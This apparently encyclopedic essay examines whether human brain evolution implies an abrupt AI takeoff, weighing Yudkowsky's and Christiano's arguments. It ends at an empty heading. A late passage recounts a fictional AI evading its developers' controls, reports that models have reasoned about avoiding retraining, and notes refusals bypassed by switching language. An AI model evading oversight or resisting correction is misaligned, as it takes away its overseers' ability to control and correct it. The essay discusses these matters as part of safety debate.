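# Does the Evolution of Human Intelligence Suggest a Sudden Jump in AI?

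## The argument and the terms it uses

Debates about how fast artificial intelligence will improve often draw on the evolution of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet within a few million years of the split between them, humans came to dominate the planet and chimpanzees did not. Some researchers infer that AI could make a similarly abrupt leap, from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others reply that the human leap had causes that AI development lacks, or that the history of one animal lineage is a poor guide to how technology develops. The question matters in practice largely because a sudden leap could leave little warning, so people who wait for AI to look dangerous before they act may act too late.

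Writers usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated some six to seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
2. Their brains are alike in plan, and the human brain is three to four times as large.
3. Their power over the world differs enormously.
4. So a modest change in a mind can produce a vast change in capability.
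5. So AI may cross a similar point, where a modest improvement brings a vast gain.

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about seven million. Either figure is roughly one per cent of the time animals have had nervous systems, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

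Overall size is only a rough way to compare human and ape brains, because some parts differ in size much more than others. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives the usual figure that a human brain is three to four times the size of a great ape's. Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, compared brain scans of the two species and found that the whole human brain was 3.71 times as large as the chimpanzee's. The differences were much smaller in the deep structures they measured, from 1.52 times for the right globus pallidus to 2.13 times for the left thalamus.

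Chimpanzee and human brains have the same parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use this similarity in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website. They write that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain the moon landings. They allow for some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans. It is hard to judge how much these differences matter, but if the rewiring explains most of the gap in intelligence, the ratio of brain sizes is close to irrelevant.

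The research group AI Impacts separates two versions of the argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with ability across the whole range of human tasks.) The first, "hominid variation", relies only on the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans and the large gap in their success. The second, "brain scaling", adds the speculation that brain size was the main difference, which would mean that more computing hardware should produce disproportionately better AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI developers can increase size quickly. Language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The enlargement from chimpanzee to human brains was about fourfold, so this growth equals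 more than five such enlargements in a row. It shows how fast AI could grow by that much, but it also makes it harder to believe that any particular fourfold enlargement is special.

### Two optimisers without foresight

The argument applies a lesson from natural selection, which produced human minds, to the development of AI. In natural selection, individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. In the simplest model, if carriers of a gene variant leave one per cent more offspring than everyone else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The variant then needs about 1,400 generations, or some 35,000 years at 25 years a generation, to go from one individual in a thousand to all but one in a thousand. Over enough variants and enough time, this produces bodies and brains that do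 very well on one measure, the number of surviving descendants, and in that sense selection is an optimisation process. A variant spreads if it helps its carriers reproduce now, whatever its later effects. One that would let their distant descendants dominate the planet, but uses a few extra calories today and brings no immediate benefit, tends to disappear.

Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developers choose a loss, a score for how far the network's output falls short of what they want, such as how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small nudge would lower the loss, and the training program nudges all of them together:

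new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss at the old parameters

The program repeats this many times on fresh data. This process has no foresight either, because the slope describes only the area immediately around the current parameters. The engineers can look ahead, and they choose the data, the loss and the general layout of the network. But *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this analogy, points out that the optimiser does most of the designing in modern machine learning, and human insight contributes only at a high level.

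Selection and training are both outer processes, meaning they build a learner. The inner process is the learning and reasoning that the finished brain or network then does. The comparison between selection and training also supports a separate argument, which concerns an AI's goals rather than how quickly it would become capable. Selection favours offspring, yet the humans it produced use contraception, so a trained AI might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Soares makes a version of this argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he warns that small deviations in a weak system can become large ones in a strong system.

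### Three inferences

People who cite the human case may be making any of three claims, and they often don't distinguish between them. The claims support different kinds of sudden change. A change can be sudden in a mind's design (its genes, or its network and training method), in its ability, or in its effect on the world.

One claim is that small changes can have large effects when they cross a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium to a lump can smoothly raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The physics is the same on both sides of the threshold, but if a million neutrons multiply by 0.99 in each round, about 43 are left after a thousand rounds, and if they multiply by 1.01 there are 21 billion. On this reading, the design of hominin brains changed gradually, as Yudkowsky and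 Soares say it did, while what those brains could do leapt. Showing that every step in the design was small therefore does not refute the claim. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment. He offers these figures as illustrations, and nobody has measured either.

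It is less clear whether the leap was in ability or only in its effects. AI Impacts words the inference cautiously, as "discontinuous progress in returns, if not in intelligence itself". A group of slightly cleverer apes might become far more powerful if the extra cleverness let them share what they knew.

The threshold claim also leaves open where AI stands relative to any threshold. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have located the human threshold by looking at primate brains from the outside, and they do not claim to know where any AI threshold lies. They concede that even if language or science was the turning point for humans, it may not be one for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that AI could instead be missing something humans never lacked, such as long-term memory. This possibility weakens the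 analogy, because the human case then shows that thresholds exist but does not help locate the next one.

A different claim, about returns, is that improvement does not get harder near the human level. If each further gain in problem-solving ability took ten times as much effort as the last, AI progress would become very slow, perhaps around the point where it matched people. If the human lineage did not face such rising difficulty, that is some reason to expect that AI will not face it there either. Yudkowsky used hominin evolution in this way in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good returns support a rise in ability that passes through the human range without a pause, but they do not imply a jump in anything. Observers might find the rise sudden only because the human range is narrow.

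The remaining claim is that a new inner process can produce change faster than the outer process that made it. Farming, writing and spaceflight all arrived within about ten thousand years, or some 400 generations, which is less than a third of the time the gene variant in the example above needs to spread. People developed them by learning and passing on knowledge, while selection had little time to alter their brains. Their abilities and the effects of those abilities grew quickly while the design of the brain barely changed, so the change looks sudden compared with the pace of the outer process. The equivalent in AI would be a system that gained more from its own learning and reasoning than it could have gained from further training in the same time.

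Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, progress might level off just past a threshold. AI Impacts says that humans reached human-level intelligence and did not go straight on to something far superior, though it adds that people usually attribute this to limits on hardware, meaning the brain.

### Good and Vinge

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This argument for runaway machine intelligence does not depend on how humans evolved. It requires only a machine good enough at machine design, and gains that do not shrink too much as each generation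 builds the next.

Three years earlier, though, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had argued from the premise that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but the further step to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. This is the claim about returns, based on how long the stages of evolution took. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a note he considered the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, and that this might be why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations, among them that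 a larger head would make a human top-heavy.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the human precedent central to his argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His reasoning is an early form of the claim about inner processes. Other animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans had left the lower animals. Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen in the days and months after the event.

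### What counts as a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. As AI Impacts reports, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People can still disagree about when a takeoff has begun and ended.

Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes with no earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year doubling takes more than 23 years. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be by far the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.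 Under Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff of a few years would be moderate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

AI Impacts looked for precedents, meaning times when world output doubled over some number of years before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this measure. Estimates of output before 3000 BC are largely guesswork.

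Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend would predict, and states its size in years of earlier progress gained at once. One set of computer chess ratings, for example, had a discontinuity in 2007 worth a little over five years, but it did not lead to a takeoff. In an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, each step might come only slightly sooner than the one before, so AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, however fast progress eventually became. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down sensibly. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model that essay discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic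 value, to all of them in about three years, without a discontinuity. Much of the argument from human evolution may likewise support fast progress without a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same point about Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for abrupt takeoff.

Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's test because it measures AI's effect on the world, and he expects AI's abilities to advance before that effect appears. In the 2021 debate, he predicts that economic growth will stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions abruptly ends human history. Until then, he argues, regulation and slow adoption will hold output close to its trend whatever the technology can do. He gives the example of vaccines. Designing one already takes about a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly get the vaccine to patients any sooner.

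## Yudkowsky's case that small improvements to brains had large returns

Yudkowsky expected abrupt advances in AI long before his exchange with Christiano. In late 2008 he debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts that appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for explosive self-improvement by an AI.) In one post, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the universe from the start but have never seen an intelligent creature. They argue about what early hominins (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, called "hominids" in older texts) might do. The believer expects brains that build on each other's ideas to design complex machines within centuries. The sceptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like this, and insists that there must be a law of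 diminishing returns. The believer asks, "Then why have brains been getting steadily larger over time?"

Yudkowsky made a fuller case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper is about the return on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra problem-solving ability a given amount of improvement, hardware or selection produces. He sketches three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same small amount, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", which is roughly Hanson's view, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion" like Good's, a self-improving AI quickly and far surpasses everyone else. Human evolution is the first evidence he gives for expecting an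 explosion, and it bears most directly on whether returns are as low as a fizzle requires.

### Why better brains did not shrink

The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories a person burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, and in newborns the share is 65 per cent. The body could use that energy for something else, such as fighting infection. Yudkowsky reasons that natural selection should roughly balance these uses. If extra energy helped reproduction more when the immune system used it than when the brain did, individuals who shifted some energy from the brain to the immune system would leave more offspring, and the shift would continue until the advantage disappeared.

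Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy. The species could keep the saving and end up with a smaller brain, or it could spend even more energy on thinking, because each unit of energy now produces more of it. Yudkowsky compares this to buying more efficient light bulbs. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will have a lower electricity bill. But if cheaper light leads people to use much more of it, total spending on lighting goes up, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

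Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky thinks their algorithms, the ways they processed information, also improved a great deal. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he would expect humans to have evolved much faster if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, had been enough. If brains still grew while their algorithms improved, extra thinking must have brought real reproductive benefits, and extra neurons must have brought real gains in thinking.

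A small model shows how much this argument rules out. Let *a* be the brain's efficiency and *e* the energy it uses, so that the amount of thinking is *a* × *e*. Let *B* be the reproductive benefit of that thinking, and *p* the cost of taking a unit of energy from the rest of the body. Selection then favours the value of *e* that makes this as large as possible:

B(a × e) − p × e

If the benefit grows with the square root of the amount of thinking, the best *e* is a/(4p²), so a brain that becomes twice as efficient should also use twice as much energy. If the benefit grows with the logarithm, the best *e* is 1/p, whatever the brain's efficiency. If the benefit levels off faster than a logarithm, more efficient brains should shrink. A growing brain therefore counts against the logarithmic returns of the fizzle, but not against diminishing returns in general. Square-root returns also diminish,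 since doubling the benefit takes four times as much thinking. Yudkowsky likewise concludes only that the returns were not "sharply diminishing".

In the model, brains could also grow because energy became easier to get. If hominins found richer food, *p* would fall and the brain would grow even with logarithmic returns and no better algorithms. A more competitive social life could also make brains grow by raising the value of thinking. Brain growth alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these explanations from Yudkowsky's.

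Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees is very weak evidence of how much ability a larger brain would gain with its algorithms unchanged. Difficult births may have limited head size, although the mothers of some people with unusually large heads survived. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he infers that selection for size has not been strong in recent evolution, and that the returns on either size or thinking may have levelled off. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and disease could explain some of that, and some people with brains 25 per cent larger than average are not superintelligent.

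The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian goes further, telling Scientific American that diminishing returns from adding brain cells are "very likely". Communication between cells already takes four fifths of the energy the human cortex uses, and connecting them seems to get harder as brains grow. This is a reason to doubt that size alone would keep bringing gains, but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms made additional cells more valuable.

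Yudkowsky infers from brain size that reaching human intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware. Even with five million years of improved algorithms, the brain did not have to become a hundred times larger. He made an earlier version of this argument in 2008, observing that the human brain is four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and that most of the architecture seems to be the same. Hanson replied that the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that selection had not met diminishing returns. The fourfold difference limits how much extra hardware the step from ape to human needed, but judging whether the gain in intelligence was large or small for that increase requires a scale of intelligence that covers both species, and nobody has one.

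The figure puts an upper limit on how much hardware the step from ape to human needed. But we can't say whether the gain in intelligence was large or small relative to that hardware, because nobody has a scale of intelligence that covers both species.

### The pace of change and the missing rivals

If each improvement to hominin brains had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed. Yudkowsky gives 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard for natural selection, it should have taken about 32 million years.

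Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that these are just three named points in the fossil record and the steps between them need not be equal. He replies, while describing this as waving his hands, that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to have changed at a steady or moderately increasing rate. This is weak evidence about ability, because a steady increase in brain volume could go with almost any pattern of gains in what the brain could do.

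His other argument is that diminishing returns should have produced rivals. If full grammar was much harder to evolve than protolanguage, which is simple speech with words but little grammar, then chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominins were slowly developing grammar. More generally, when the leader's progress slows, the others should come close to catching up. Yudkowsky compares intelligence to poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the "poison niche" by having far better poison than its nearest competitor. One species does dominate the niche for intelligence, so he infers that returns to intelligence did not fall in the same way.

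This argument works only if other species were under selection for the same abilities. If selection was not pushing chimpanzees towards language, they would not have developed it however easy or hard the later steps were. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, which led to politics and to more selection for outwitting others, and that this "cascade" never started in chimpanzees. If so, their failure to develop similar abilities is little evidence about the returns to later improvements. Neanderthals were a much closer rival, and their disappearance could make the lead of *Homo sapiens* look larger than it was while both species were alive.

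### How quickly a useful mutation spreads

Population genetics gives Yudkowsky a firmer argument, because it limits how much selection can do in a given time. A new mutation begins with a single carrier. Even if it is useful, that carrier may die young or happen not to pass it on, so most useful mutations disappear by chance. Suppose carriers leave on average 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every one that other individuals leave. In the standard model, where the number of offspring varies at random, the chance *p* that the mutation eventually spreads through the population satisfies

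1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

For small *s*, this gives the mutation a chance of about 2*s* of spreading. If it does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation. In a population of *N*, the ratio has to rise from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*², which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. Its chance of spreading is about 6 per cent, so on average it must arise some 17 times before it spreads. It then takes about 875 generations to spread through the population, or nearly 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. If each change had to finish spreading before the next could begin, six million years, or about 240,000 generations, would have allowed only some 270 changes.

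The order of mutations matters because some are useful only in combination. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common, and a mutation C that depends on both must wait until B is common too. Machinery with many interdependent parts therefore takes a long time to evolve, even under intense selection. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new organ. It also suggests that there were few successive redesigns between the two. If a few hundred sequential steps were enough to get from an ape's mind to one that could eventually build spacecraft, the two designs may be quite similar.

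But the figure of 270 depends heavily on the assumptions. With an advantage of 10 per cent, each change takes about 262 generations, which leaves time for more than 900 changes. Changes can also overlap, since selection can begin to favour B when only half the population has A. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time it takes for the right mutation to appear.

More importantly, changes that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time, and sexual reproduction brings them together in the same individuals. If a hundred were spreading at any moment, the same six million years would allow some 27,000 changes, and the difference between the two brains would no longer look small. But the number of births and deaths limits how much selection can do at once. If the effects multiply, a person with a hundred mutations that each increase surviving offspring by 3 per cent would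 leave about 19 times as many as a person with none, though hardly anyone would be at either extreme. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, arguing that when one trait decides who has children, other traits can explain less of the variation in the number of offspring.

So the calculation limits how deep the redesign could be, but not how much could change in total. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold for general intelligence, because there had been enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation. The gap might come from many changes added together instead of one last missing part.

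### Did stronger selection hide falling returns?

The argument from the fossil record is about progress over time, but the claim about returns is about progress for a given amount of selection. If selection on brains became stronger, the first would not be a reliable guide to the second. Suppose brains improved by the same amount in two successive periods of a million years, but selection on them was ten times as strong in the second. Progress would look steady, yet each unit of selection would have produced only a tenth as much improvement in the second period as in the first.

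Yudkowsky accepts that selection on hominin brains almost certainly intensified, because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on having a better one. He writes that a contest between two humans, unlike one between scorpions, is much more likely to be decided by brains than by armour plating. This differs somewhat from his 2008 account, which described hominins as "walking at a constant rate" up an unusually favourable slope, although it also mentioned stronger selection on brain-related genes. If selection intensified, a steady or slightly accelerating fossil record is not enough to rule out diminishing returns.

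Yudkowsky replies first that brain size seems to have grown faster over time, so selection could have intensified somewhat without its returns falling. His second reply uses the formulas for how mutations spread. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is a tenth as likely to spread and takes ten times as long to do so. If the advantage in the earlier example fell from 3 per cent to 0.003 per cent, a single mutation would need about 875,000 generations to spread, far more than have passed since the split from chimpanzees. He concludes that the benefit of each successful mutation cannot have become tiny, or brain evolution would practically have stopped. He thinks this holds even if genetic change has been a hundred times faster since the start of farming, as one 2007 study claimed. Much of that change may have affected traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat, rather than the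 brain.

This reply puts a lower limit on how much each mutation helped its carriers reproduce, but not on how much it improved their thinking. Yudkowsky notes that the two could differ if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, because being very slightly cleverer can then bring a large reproductive reward. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better than other AIs.

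The formulas also don't include how often useful mutations arise. Useful mutations accumulate at roughly the number that arise in each generation multiplied by 2*s*. If they became ten times as rare while fiercer competition made the reproductive advantage of each ten times as large, they would accumulate at the same rate as before. We could not tell from the fossil record or the lower limit on *s* that brains had become much harder to improve.

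Yudkowsky replies that intensified selection should make people suspect a huge difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, produced by a great deal of selection with merely proportional returns. If he is right, that is evidence against the fizzle, but he gives up much of the idea that a small improvement had an enormous effect, because the improvement was not small.

### Stall or breakthrough

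Yudkowsky's final step goes from selection to minds that improve themselves. Selection worked on hominin brains through random mutation and recombination, with no foresight, and its method did not change fundamentally during that time. If such a process could make large gains, he argues, researchers who become cleverer as they redesign their own minds should make them much faster. He also sees no reason for the problem to become suddenly harder just above the human level, given how badly people do at tasks like multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads. (Whether something selection found easy would also be easy for engineers is a separate dispute.)

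The important difference is that each improvement in a self-improving AI helps to find the next, while in Yudkowsky's model of human evolution, a better brain did not make selection any better at improving brains. He compares the AI's feedback to reinvesting the interest on a bond. With a constant investment, the total return rises in a straight line, y = m × t. Reinvesting the return makes growth proportional to the current total, dy/dt = m × y, so the total grows exponentially.

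More hardware can add to the feedback, because a better algorithm helps an AI more when it runs on more computers. Similarly, spending a million dollars to make everything one per cent more efficient is a bad investment for a company worth ten million dollars but a good one for a company worth a billion. In 2008 Yudkowsky contrasted hominin brains, which grew roughly fivefold over five million years, with an AI that might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

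From this he predicts that a self-improving system will usually either stall because it cannot find improvements that matter, or break through into an intelligence explosion as each improvement makes the next easier. Some minds might make slow, steady progress in between, but he expects that range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards the explosion. In the 2008 debate he called a gradual outcome the "soft-takeoff keyhole", because he thought it would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape.

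A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a mind's ability depends on the total effort *E* that has gone into improving it. That effort can come from outside at a constant rate, as in Yudkowsky's picture of evolution, or from the mind itself at a rate equal to its current ability.

| Ability after total effort *E* | Growth with constant outside effort | Growth when the mind improves itself |
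|---|---|---|
| *E*² | With the square of time | Becomes infinite in a finite time |
| *E* | In a straight line | Exponential |
| Square root of *E* | With the square root of time | In a straight line |
| Logarithm of *E* | With the logarithm of time | Still roughly with the logarithm of time |

The first two rows are breakthroughs, and the last is close to a stall. But square-root returns produce steady growth, and this doesn't require precise tuning. If ability grows with any power of *E* between 0 and 1, self-improvement continues without stopping or running away, although it becomes very steep as the power approaches 1. The prediction therefore depends on returns that are at least roughly proportional to effort. The growth of hominin brains is compatible with lower returns, and the rest of the evolutionary evidence can't settle the question because selection may have been stronger.

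This does not make a slow takeoff safe to assume. The table shows the shape of growth but not its speed, so a fast computer might pass through the human range quickly even if growth is linear. Real returns could also vary with the level of ability, so a system might improve slowly for years and then reach a level where improvements are easy to find.

The prediction is also hard to test on AI systems that people are still helping to improve. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that all AIs of the time stalled without outside help, as he expected. Steady progress with human researchers does not refute him, because the researchers can keep improving a system that would have stalled by itself. But it does suggest that AI could get past this stalling more gradually, taking over the research piece by piece while people supply whatever it still lacks.

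### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky returns to human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, whose first chapter is called "Humanity's Special Power". *Resources for Chapter 1*, a page on the book's website, lists among the chapter's topics whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Elsewhere on the site, he and Soares suggest that any of a dozen factors, such as AIs becoming able to build smarter AIs, could be the "missing piece" that lets one company's AI pull away from the rest, as humanity pulled away from other animals. But they also write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their conclusion. They think a fast takeoff would leave less time to act, but a slower one would end the same way.

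In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump much more than its authors admit. They say that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, meaning to make it pursue what people intend. Collier replied that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can learn from earlier systems and will have more than one chance. She found it hard to believe that disaster would be certain without "some radical discontinuity". She also complained that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction and never defends it, though she noted that Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depended on it.

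The philosopher William MacAskill made a related objection. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use large amounts of AI labour to help align the next generation of systems and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences would be like.

Max Harms, who works at the institute Yudkowsky founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that explosive self-improvement was "not load bearing" for the book's main arguments. In the discussion under his reply, Clara Collier agreed that her term had been too extreme, but stood by the narrower claim that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI able to take over and the systems before it.

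Much of the discussion concerned Sable, the book's fictional AI, which works out how to evade its developers' controls when they leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier read this as an AI suddenly gaining new abilities. A defender of the book replied that Sable does the same sort of thing as earlier models, only better, since models in 2024 had already reasoned about how to avoid retraining. The defender also argued that the three technical advances behind Sable are comparable to the differences between successive generations of real systems, and thought the story was somewhat stranger than current trends would suggest without requiring anything magical.

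Clara Collier answered that this creates a different problem, because if Sable's behaviour is just a stronger version of what earlier models did, studying their failures should help people control it. The defender pointed to earlier safeguards that had failed. For example, companies had trained chatbots to refuse requests for drug recipes in English, and users got around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier agreed that such failures call for more care as systems improve, but other safeguards had worked, and she did not think the failures proved that every future method would fail.

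Another participant rejected the idea of one decisive system. This participant expected AI to take over more and more of the world's work and decisions while people kept correcting its faults, so there would never be a release that they had to get right the first time. Harms thought that experience with weaker AI would be useful but would not be experience with an AI that could take over, and that at some point people would have to rely on their methods when they could no longer recover from failure.

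That reply requires only that AI cross a threshold in what it can do, and a smooth rise in ability could take it across, as the earlier argument from human evolution allowed. But if the rise is smooth, the last system below the threshold will closely resemble the first one above it. What people learn from the earlier system should then often apply to the later one, unless the AI behaves differently because it can now succeed. The disaster Yudkowsky and Soares describe could therefore still follow gradual progress, but it is much harder to be certain that it would.

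## Christiano's case that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence

Yudkowsky takes the human leap as evidence about intelligence, but Christiano thinks it reveals more about natural selection. He explained why in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, revisited some of Hanson's older arguments and added new ones. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who later criticised the reasoning, named it the "changing selection pressures argument", according to a wiki entry of that title.

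In the post, Christiano's general argument for gradual change is that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it comes first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much effect on the world as a better one. He thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Chimpanzees look like another exception, because they are in a sense a worse version of humans but have hardly any effect on the world. He called this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one.

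### What selection rewarded

In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on the abilities that gave humans their advantage, which are making technology, doing science and building up shared knowledge. It must depend on them to some extent, or evolution would never have produced humans. But if selection was mostly for other traits, it could easily have missed simple changes that would make an ape much better at technology or culture. Later, as the animals and their surroundings changed, those abilities became advantageous, and selection started to favour them.

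An invented example shows how this produces a leap. Suppose an animal has two traits, climbing and copying others, each scored out of 100. The first improvement to a trait adds 10 points, and each later one adds 90% as much as the one before, because selection uses up the easy improvements first. Selection makes one improvement per step. It favours climbing for 20 steps, then the animal's surroundings change and selection favours copying instead.

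| Step | Climbing | Copying | Copying, if selection had favoured it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| 10 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 20 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| 25 | 88 | 41 | 93 |

Selection worked at the same pace throughout, and whichever trait it favoured improved smoothly. But someone who measured only copying would see no progress for 20 steps and then a jump to 41 points. If selection had favoured copying from the start, steps 20 to 25 would have added only 5 points.

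Christiano thinks the last column describes AI developers. They want their systems to be useful and will keep wanting this, so they should find the easy gains in usefulness early. He therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, although properties that nobody is trying to improve may change abruptly.

Christiano argues that selection has no foresight and acts mainly on individuals. A group that pools its knowledge may do far better than its rivals, but an individual who passes on a useful skill gains very little from doing so. This is his reply to the possible objection that selection always favoured surviving offspring, and that humans have done extremely well by that measure.

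The example leaves out thresholds. Suppose copying is nearly worthless below 40 points but greatly improves the animal's success above that. If selection had favored copying from the start, the animal's success would still leap, but at step 5 instead of step 25. Steady effort on the right trait would make the leap happen earlier but wouldn't remove it.

Christiano answers that a leap matters less if it comes early. If some kind of general reasoning is extremely helpful, he argues, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so AI will acquire it while still weak in most other ways. Human ancestors acquired it when they already had a highly developed ape brain. Yudkowsky thought it "very plausibly true" that AI would become general while still weaker than a human, but he did not think it would have to stay weak for years, because its developers could then run it on a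 hundred times as much hardware.

### How much one leap should change a forecast

Christiano also made the point in terms of probability. If there is a good chance that selection alone explains the leap from apes to humans, then the leap cannot be strong evidence that intelligence is unlike other technologies, even though it looks very unlike the normal course of technology.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is one chance in five that intelligence is "jumpy", meaning that it tends to advance in leaps even when somebody is steadily trying to improve it. Assume that if this is so, a leap like the human one was certain. If it is not so, the leap would have happened only if selection had neglected the relevant abilities in the way Christiano describes, which has some probability *q*. Seeing the leap then changes the odds like this:

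new odds of jumpiness = old odds ÷ q

If *q* is a half, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, so the probability rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. If *q* is a tenth, the probability rises to 71 per cent.

The dispute is therefore largely about *q*. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts available often don't deserve a high prior probability. That warning is fair, but much of Christiano's account is hardly in doubt, since nobody thinks selection was rewarding chimpanzees for science. It is less clear that the lack of such selection was enough to produce so large a gap.

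### Yudkowsky's reply

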